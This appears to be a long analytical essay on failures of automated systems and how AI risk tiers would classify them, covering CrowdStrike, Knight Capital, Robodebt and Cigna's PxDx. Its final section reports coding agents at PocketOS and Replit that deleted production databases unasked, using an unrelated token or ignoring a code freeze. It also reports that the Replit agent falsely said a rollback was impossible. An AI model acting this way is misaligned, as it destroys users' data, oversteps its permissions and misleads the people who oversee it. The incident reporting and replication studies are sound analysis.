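The CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate quoted in TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. It halted flights and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors that had been online before the update were online again.

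*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the cloud monitoring and insurance company Parametrix, is the usual source for the cost. It estimates the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Losses averaged $6 million per manufacturer and $143 million per airline. Healthcare lost the most of any sector, $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

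Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, another firm that analyses cyber risk, put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reported. The firms made these estimates within days of the outage. Parametrix's total leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and companies outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was probably higher.

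Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion covers only some of the 8.5 million machines, so if it is right, the average loss per computer was at least $635. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1 per cent of the machines, 85,000 would have crashed, which at $635 each would have cost about $54 million. CrowdStrike would very likely have noticed the problem then, because computers crashed as soon as the sensor used the new rule.

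The shared-fault formula needs a small change for CrowdStrike. Knight's losses depended on how long SMARS kept trading, but CrowdStrike's file did its damage once per computer, and withdrawing it could only protect computers that hadn't yet loaded it. The harm then depended on how long each crashed computer stayed out of use. For this kind of fault, a stop button helps much less than releasing the file to a small group of computers first.

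### Where the AI tiers put the two systems

Neither the AI Act nor the frontier frameworks existed in 2012, but their current tests can still be applied to both systems. SMARS would probably not count as an AI system under the Act, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and nothing in the SEC's account suggests that SMARS inferred anything from data.

Falcon is a harder case because its sensor contains machine-learning models, so the product may well include an AI system. But it is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act. The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, and Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission repeats this exclusion in its draft guidelines.

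For the entry to apply, the draft also requires the user to be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical, and the infrastructure to be digital networks and services, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry doesn't list hospitals or airlines, which lost heavily in the outage.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system, and an AI system that monitors a power grid's network for cyberattacks as an example of one that is not. This distinction makes sense if the main danger from a security tool is that it misses an attack, because the grid's own safety systems still work. It doesn't fit software that can bring down the system it runs on, as CrowdStrike's sensor did when it crashed the computers it was protecting.

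The frontier frameworks would not have applied to either company, since neither failure involved a frontier model. The size of the losses can still be compared with the frameworks' limits.

| Test | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| AI system under the EU Act? | Probably not | Possibly the sensor, but the faulty rule wasn't part of its AI |
| High-risk use under the Act? | No, trading isn't listed | Unlikely, since security-only components are excluded |
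| Reaches a frontier capability threshold? | No | No |
| Loss of hundreds of billions of dollars (OpenAI's framework)? | No, $460 million | No, $5.4 billion on Parametrix's estimate |
| Loss of over $1 billion from a single incident (California's SB 53)? | No | Yes, but the other conditions aren't met |

The CrowdStrike outage would easily pass the single-incident test, since one file caused all the crashes and the estimated loss was more than five times the dollar minimum. But an accidental crash isn't on the list of conduct that SB 53 covers. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily comes closer to fitting the outage, because Falcon had deep access to millions of computers. However, that threshold also requires the capacity for sabotage, which a file of detection rules lacks.

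Missing a failure that didn't involve AI is hardly a flaw in an AI tier, so a fairer test is to imagine AI doing the same work. If Knight had used machine learning to decide how to split its orders, SMARS could have been an AI system, but the Act would still not have made it high-risk. Macfarlanes reports ESMA's view that AI in trading currently falls outside the high-risk class, though the classification is subject to annual review.

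Similarly, if a language model had written CrowdStrike's faulty rule, a capability test would not have predicted the outage, because filling in a 21st field takes hardly any skill. Replacing the people with AI changes almost nothing in the table except the first row.

### Ordinary faults with ordinary remedies

One could object that these were ordinary software faults that engineers already knew how to prevent. A second technician could have checked Knight's eighth server, and one extra line of code might have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. Almost any program can repeat a mistake, so an AI law covering every such program would become a law about software in general. Regulators would have less time for problems specific to AI, such as decisions nobody can explain.

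The objection is largely right about trading. Rule 15c3-5 would apply to an AI system sending orders through a US broker just as it applied to SMARS. In the EU, ESMA wants firms to consider their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment that the trading rules already require. Macfarlanes adds that firms should account for the risks of generative AI when they set their order limits. A trader who replaces a fixed routine with a neural network is therefore still bound by the limits, even though the AI Act doesn't treat trading as high-risk. Adding trading to Annex III would bring more duties but do little to limit the number of orders.

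The argument is weaker for CrowdStrike. In its analysis, the company describes staged release as an improvement made after the outage, whereas the SEC could cite a specific rule that Knight had broken. Knight also bore most of the loss from its own mistake, although some other traders got worse prices that morning. Much of the cost of CrowdStrike's error fell on airlines and hospitals that had no part in writing or testing the faulty update, and insurance was likely to cover only a small share of their losses. A supplier that doesn't pay for most of the damage has less reason to accept the delay of a staged release.

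Both companies also knew the remedy but did not apply it consistently. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the SMARS group did not. CrowdStrike tested its sensor versions thoroughly but was less careful with the files it sent out between versions. Putting either product in a higher AI tier might have prompted a better review, but Knight's experience with Rule 15c3-5 suggests that a formal review can confirm that controls exist without checking whether they would stop a fault.

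These cases give no reason to extend AI tiers to all software, but they limit what a buyer can infer from a low tier. An AI system outside the high-risk class may face strict limits on what it can do in a minute, as a trading system does, or it may be able to change millions of computers at once, with only the supplier's release process to limit the damage.

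## Robodebt and Cigna: small automated decisions against many people

Wrong demands for money that reach one person at a time are easier to miss than a crashed computer or the failure at Knight, where staff could see within minutes that something was wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out such demands for more than four years. More than a decade ago, the American health insurer Cigna introduced a system for refusing small medical bills in bulk, and a lawsuit over it is still going on.

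### A year's income divided by 26

Australia works out social security payments by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in each fortnight, and those who earned more receive less. The government already had income figures from the tax office, and from about July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services used them to look for overpayments. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment, describes the procedure:

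1. The department spread a person's income from the tax records evenly over a period, which gave an assumed income for each fortnight.
2. It compared this with the income the person had reported at the time.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it told the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person didn't supply enough information, it recorded a debt. It then collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

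A simplified example with invented figures shows what could go wrong. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight. The first A$100 of earnings doesn't count, and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income, and receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights.

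| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |
| Apparent debt | None | A$5,850 |

Her tax record is accurate, she reported her income correctly, and the program's arithmetic is right. The only mistake is the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who did earn A$1,000 every fortnight, so a trial on people with steady jobs would not have revealed the mistake.

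Many people on benefits don't have steady jobs. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The scheme also left recipients to prove the department wrong. A critic of the scheme told LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, that a yearly total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. The warehouse worker would have to prove that she had earned nothing in each of 13 fortnights,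 perhaps after her old employer had closed.

### Four years, 433,000 people

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report. In passages that Beach quotes, the inquiry found that government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began, advising in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. A note to ministers in February 2015 said that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

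Instead, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, since the settlement has a category for debts that, when properly recalculated, were at least as large as the sum collected. Averaging couldn't distinguish them from people like the warehouse worker.

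The formula for a shared fault gives:

270 people a day × 1,600 days × A$4,070 = about A$1.76 billion

Robodebt added about one person every five minutes, while Knight's trading program made almost 89,000 trades a minute. Robodebt did so much damage because it ran for so long. Beach considers that its lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, but the scheme continued for about two and a half more years. At its average pace, stopping it then would have spared nearly 250,000 people.

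The fault was already known in those years. A tribunal had rejected averaging in numerous cases, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. The main problem was that officials expected the scheme to bring in money, so the people who could stop it had little reason to, as with payment protection insurance.

In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's regulator of banks and insurers. A class action was settled for about A$112 million in 2021, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the payments went out in 2022.

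The inquiry then made thousands of documents public. The claimants' lawyers used them to argue that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, before any court had ruled on that argument, and the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

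About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the compensation averages at most A$3,800 each. The article puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for.

Most people whose debts came entirely from averaging and who paid some of the money can take a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence or apply for an individual assessment. The lawyers expect to finish the individual payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Beach refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts, and the new settlement covers people close to those who died if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The government could cancel the debts with a single decision, but by then people had already gone without food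 or borrowed money to pay them.

The inquiry called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Its crudeness matters for risk tiers because the method needed nothing more advanced than division and a comparison.

### Cigna's list of codes

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum used company documents and interviews with former staff to describe a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Doctors' bills include one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's condition. Cigna's software checks the two codes against a list of the conditions that justify each test, and if they match, Cigna pays automatically.

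If the codes don't match, the bill goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said signing 50 took ten seconds.

The documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused about 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

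One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. After he appealed, Cigna said the test had been unnecessary because he had no documented history of the deficiency, though he was unlikely to have one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cigna had previously paid many small bills without question because refusing them cost too much. A nurse and then a doctor had to look at a claim before Cigna could refuse it, which could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, so it would have lost money on each refusal under the old procedure. The cost of a proper review had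 in effect limited the number of refusals, and automation removed that limit.

### What Cigna says

Cigna calls PxDx a simple process for paying doctors faster. It says that:

- the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures
- 94 per cent of the claims that go through it are paid automatically
- doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected diagnosis code, or appeal
- most patients pay nothing extra, because a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for a refused test
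- the savings go to the employers and others whose plans it runs

These points don't contradict the number of refusals. If Cigna approved 94 per cent of claims and the other 6 per cent were the 300,000 refusals, it put about 5 million claims through the system in those two months. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may not cover the same period.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It said that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal, but it gave no other figure for the time they spent.

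It is also unclear how many of the refusals were wrong. A missing code may be a clerical slip, and some tests are unnecessary. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a House of Representatives committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals. That rate is weak evidence about the refusals as a whole, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

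Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal. Even if they had all appealed and won, this would have revealed 15,000 mistakes from the two months and left 285,000 refusals unchecked. Cigna could have learned much more from a random sample. Reviewing 1,000 refusals for ten minutes each would have taken doctors 167 hours, not much more than the 100 hours they apparently spent on all 300,000.

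### Why few people fight back

Suppose an appeal over a $350 bill takes twelve hours of phone calls and letters, and the patient values an hour at $30. The appeal costs $360 in time, so it isn't worth making even for someone certain to win. If Cigna wrongly refused 100 such bills and five patients appealed successfully, the plans it runs would still keep $33,250 of the $35,000. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that, from a cost point of view, it made sense to refuse everything and see who appealed.

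According to Cigna, the doctor who did the test often bears the loss. That should make the pattern easier to spot, since a medical practice may receive dozens of refusals and can learn which codes Cigna accepts, while a patient sees only one refusal.

The difficulty of proving the mistake is probably a better explanation for why people paid Robodebt claims than the size of the loss. A person had to find old documents, and the department could collect the money without first taking anyone to court. The average claim was about A$4,070, which was not a small sum to anyone on benefits.

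Individual letters gave little reason for suspicion, because a refusal signed by a doctor looks like a medical opinion and a debt based on tax records looks like a simple calculation. Cigna and the Australian government were better placed to notice the pattern. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had handled, and the government knew how often it was losing at the tribunal.

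Both programs had only a nominal check against harm. Cigna's doctors had to approve each refusal, and Australians could correct their income figures. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, human checks lower the chance that a failure turns into harm. If a doctor spends about a second on a claim and sees no medical record, that chance stays close to one for any mistake the codes don't reveal. A nominal check is worse than an openly missing one because an assessor who records "a physician approves every refusal" would enter a much lower figure and underestimate the risk.

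### Where the AI Act would put them

The EU AI Act has never applied to either system, but European agencies and insurers do similar work. Point 5(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, so its use is on the list. But the Act applies only to AI systems, and people wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, which involves nothing like inference. The high-risk duties would probably not apply to a European copy of Robodebt.

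If the department had trained a model to estimate each person's fortnightly income, the Act would classify it as high-risk. The filter for narrow tasks wouldn't exempt it, because estimating someone's income is profiling. Article 27 would require the department to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to state how often it intends to use the system and which groups are likely to be affected. Under Article 86, people could ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision. Such a model might well have been more accurate than dividing annual income by 26, but the department would have more duties when using it.

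Handling health-insurance claims isn't on the list. Point 5(c) names only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Insurers do both when they decide whom to cover and what to charge, whereas they decide whether to pay a bill after the patient has been treated. Only the named uses count, even if someone could argue that judging a test medically unnecessary is a kind of risk assessment.

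Point 5(a) mentions healthcare services as part of public assistance. It could cover a public health fund that refuses treatment, or a private company that makes those decisions on the fund's behalf. It wouldn't cover an insurer running a private employer's plan, which is Cigna's role in the lawsuit.

PxDx probably isn't an AI system either, since it compares codes with a list that people wrote. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, although Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" in its formal answer to the lawsuit. Cigna's separate statement that the system involves no artificial intelligence is much more plausible and, if true, would keep PxDx outside the Act in the EU.

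| | Robodebt | Cigna's PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| AI system under the Act? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Use on the high-risk list? | Yes, reclaiming public benefits | No, unless it decides on public benefits |
| High-risk as built? | No | No |
| High-risk if a trained model did the same work? | Yes | No, for a private insurer |

The frontier frameworks would not cover either system. Neither needs any notable AI capability, and Robodebt's A$1.76 billion over four years is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

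### Laws that apply without AI

Robodebt supports part of the argument for leaving systems with readable, fixed rules to other laws. Lawyers saw the flaw in its method before the scheme started, and tribunals later rejected the method. But each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and the department kept using the method for everyone else.

Administrative law can also deal with the burden of proof. German social law, for example, requires an agency to establish the facts itself. The agency may fully automate a decision only if nothing about the case calls for an official, and it must consider relevant facts that the person reports and the program would miss. Under such a rule, a yearly total would be a reason to investigate, and the agency would have to ask the employer for the payslips before it claimed a debt.

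Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whether by AI or a simple program, if they have legal effects or affect people in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Refusing benefits or claiming a debt clearly has legal effects. Refusing to pay one $350 bill probably does too, if the patient has a contractual right to the payment.

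A company's refusals can still count as "solely" automated even if its doctors click on each one. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that token human involvement isn't enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. On that reasoning, a system that picks out claims for doctors to sign in batches would probably be making the decisions itself.

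The GDPR has stricter conditions for health data, such as diagnosis codes. Fully automated decisions based on such data need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 35 also requires an organisation that processes health data "on a large scale" to assess the risks in advance. The GDPR therefore takes volume into account, even for a program too simple to fall under the AI Act.

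A weakness of the GDPR is that many of its protections depend on individuals to use them. The main safeguards under Article 22 are the rights to ask for a human review, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. Robodebt also let people respond before it recorded a debt. If only one person in twenty objects, most mistakes go uncorrected. Data protection authorities can investigate without waiting for a complaint, but they first have to know where to look.

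Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, four months after the ProPublica article, under older American laws. They rely on ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, and on a California law against unfair business practices. California also requires a licensed doctor who is competent in the relevant field to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. None of these laws requires the patients to show that Cigna used AI.

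In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did so because they used the system. The court rejected the idea that this wording lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a court generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling wasn't a finding about what Cigna's doctors actually did.

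The patients lost other parts of the case. The court dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms in their plans that covered the tests. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx hadn't handled their bills. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, claimed the money too late. Cigna had refused to pay in February 2018, and his plan allowed three years to sue. Rentsch said he had learned about the system from ProPublica, but by his own account a refusal letter had already mentioned it. People who don't recognise a small loss as part of a larger pattern can easily miss such a deadline.

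By August 2026 two of the patients, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties asked the court for deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to sue on behalf of everyone affected and 15 March 2027 for the last written argument about it. The court had earlier scheduled the trial to start on 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

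The patients' request to sue as a group matters more than usual because each of them would otherwise have to sue separately over a bill of a few hundred dollars. They say that Cigna applied one policy to everybody. Cigna replies that its reasons for denial differ from test to test and from claim to claim, so a court can't judge them together. California's SB 53 leaves a similar question open because it doesn't define "single incident."

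## Coding agents that deleted databases and files, 2025 and 2026

Unlike Robodebt and PxDx, which were crude programs that no capability test would have flagged, coding agents use some of the strongest language models on sale. They write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and in 2025 and 2026 several of them destroyed data with commands that a beginner could have typed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

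PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a database's storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the API token it needed, a kind of password that lets programs give Railway instructions, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.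 The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database, the one customers were using, was gone.

The backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

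When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation afterward whether or not it is true. The agent probably had been given the rule against destructive commands, though, because Crane says it matches both Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project.

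Railway published its own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request and the token's powers, but he lists other token types limited to one workspace or project, contrary to Crane's claim that every Railway token gives full access. He concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which type to pick. He also disputes Crane's belief that the backups were lost, saying that they only looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard and that the company also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster.

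The data came back on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. PocketOS's customers had a weekend of disruption but did not permanently lose three months of bookings.

Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface, which protects customers from careless employees and faulty scripts as well as AI agents.

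PocketOS still didn't get an exact restoration by Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because it couldn't put the data back without Railway's help and people had already turned up for their cars. Recovery also depended on how the data was deleted. Another Railway customer, a science education business, asked for the same help after an accidental command erased data inside its database. The reply, in the Railway help forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume.

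### Replit, a project folder and a television season

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business run by Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told the agent many times not to make changes without permission, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *SNARE* (2026), a test for overeager behaviour in coding agents, cites an incident report of 1,206 lost records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

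The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Had Lemkin believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. Railway's dashboard similarly made PocketOS's recoverable backups look lost.

The evidence for the September 2026 case is much weaker. A developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* covered the post, which the developer has since deleted. Fadilpašić (2026) wrote about the same case on the same site two days later in *'I broke something'*, so the two articles aren't independent reports.

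In October the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* gives two accounts. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Everyone agrees that the backup failed and the raw footage survived, so the whole season had to be edited again. Wang and colleagues, who checked 253 reports of agent incidents, count this as one of two reports that the most detailed source contradicts. It shouldn't count as a deletion by an AI agent unless better evidence appears.

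| Case | Loss | Who confirms that an agent did it? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | SaaStr's production database | The customer and Replit's chief executive | Rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database, with backups apparently gone | The customer and Railway | Full, after about two days |
| Project files, September 2026 | 48,218 files | One developer, in a deleted post | Not known |
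| Television edit, October 2026 | A finished season | Unnamed sources, whom the broadcaster contradicts | New edit from raw footage |

Reports were still appearing in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware published *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Renumbering pages is one of the simplest tasks anyone could give an agent.

### Counting the deletions

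Published counts of such accidents vary widely. In August 2026 Channel Dive, a trade publication, found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents had wiped data or live systems. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 cases in which AI systems harmed companies without any attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data-security company with a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

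The researchers started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and practitioners' reports. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand, leaving 344 incidents relevant to businesses, including the 188. Deletion of data or code was the most common type of real-world damage, with 65 cases. Almost all of them involved a coding agent that could run commands or change a code repository without a confirmation step.

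The report's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but the report doesn't state this. Its chart shows 69 deletions instead of 65 and 10 cases of financial harm instead of 19. The collection also includes stalled robotaxis and a retailer's exposed chatbot records, which have little to do with agents deleting things. An earlier version lists three runaway loops that each cost $47,000, some of which may be the same incident. That version also states that PocketOS lost some data permanently, which Crane and Railway both contradict.

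Halamish and Tokarev point out that companies rarely publicise undramatic failures, so their collection probably misses many. The collection is reasonable evidence that coding agents without a confirmation step delete things they shouldn't, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) applied stricter rules in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicate reports and required a supporting quotation for every record, and a second person checked the labels. Their 487 records include 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which harmed somebody. They warn against turning these numbers into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs went without trouble. The registry also covers only generative and physically embodied systems, so it excludes Robodebt and PxDx regardless of how many people they harmed.

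Wang and colleagues found 13 cases without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. The increase could mean that agents became more dangerous, but people also used them more, and journalists had learned to look for such stories.

Of the 207 incidents and exploits in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 44 per cent involved overwriting files, 39 per cent involved deleting them, and 42 per cent reached files outside the project. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 16,586 problem reports filed on the software site GitHub about coding models and agent tools, and confirmed 547 as safety issues. That is 3.3 per cent of the reports examined, and it does not measure the share of tasks that go wrong.

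### What a better model changes

Crane expected AI companies to reply that he should have used a better model, and answered that he had used the best one on the market. That was slightly out of date, since TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that Opus 4.6 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April. It was still one of the strongest models available. But a single accident can't settle whether stronger models have fewer of them. For that, it helps to separate three quantities:

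accidents = sessions × share of sessions with a hazard × chance that the agent triggers it

A hazard here is something like an access token with too many permissions left in an unrelated file. On the optimistic view, a stronger model should notice more hazards and misread fewer instructions, so it should make fewer mistakes in the same situation. The pessimistic view is that people give a stronger model more work and more access, and so more chances to make a harmful mistake.

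Wang and colleagues provide the best 2026 evidence on the last term. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline as 108 test cases and ran them with agents built on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each case had a control identical except for the cause blamed in the incident report. In the Replit case, for example, the agent had to fix a bug in a project whose automated tests used the live database, while in the control the tests used a temporary one. Ordinary code, rather than another AI model, checked whether the agent had done the damage.

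The five models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of the controls. In the Replit case, a year after the original accident, current models wiped the production data in about half the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 controls. Because every test case started from a known accident, these rates apply only where a hazard is present and would be far too high as estimates for everyday use.

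Replacing the worst of the five models with the best would prevent nearly half of the accidents, if people used both in the same way. But the best one still failed almost one time in five. Wang and colleagues also found that much of the harm happened because the agent never saw the hazard, and a more skilled agent avoids this only if it uses its skill to look. When they added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, and to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83 and 98 per cent in the same test.

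The evidence for the pessimistic view is less direct. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended, rather than to any new model. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out others, because models improved while agents' permissions and use expanded. Companies presumably gave agents more freedom partly because the models had improved.

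In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 8 per cent of the records about agents that need approval involve real harm, compared with 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. They explain that this comparison is misleading because the records on agents that need approval come almost entirely from security researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anybody, whereas many of those on autonomous agents describe actual accidents. Anthropic found that people are involved in fewer tool calls on complex tasks than on simple ones, which is better evidence that harder work brings less supervision, though it doesn't measure accidents.

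A new model that triggers hazards less often can still cause more accidents if customers use it more or give it more access. Suppose, as an invented example, that customers run a million coding sessions a day on one model, one session in 10,000 contains a hazard, and the agent triggers it 30 per cent of the time. That gives 30 accidents a day. If a new model halves that rate to 15 per cent and use doesn't change, there are 15 accidents a day. But if customers respond by running three times as many sessions, and by giving agents access that doubles the share with a hazard, there are 90. Nobody has published the number of sessions or the share with a hazard for any real coding agent, so it isn't possible to say which outcome is closer to the truth.

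Greater capability may also help an agent reach the dangerous step. Deleting a volume takes one request, but the agent at PocketOS first had to search other files for a token and write a request that Railway would accept. A weaker agent might have stopped at the mismatched credential and reported an error. Carrying out a simple action may therefore take some skill, although searching files for a token is not advanced, and a beginner with the same token could have done the same damage.

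Halamish and Tokarev expect crude deletions to become rarer as companies add basic controls, and hidden errors, such as invented records that pass for real data, to take their place. These errors can take longer to notice than a deleted database, which is apparent within minutes. If Halamish and Tokarev are right, the number of deletions could fall without reducing the total harm from agents.

### One request or two million

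A single request did all the damage in the PocketOS accident, so a limit on requests per minute would not have prevented it. A stop button would not have helped either, because no one can notice and react to an unexpected deletion in nine seconds. The undo window and a narrower token would have helped.

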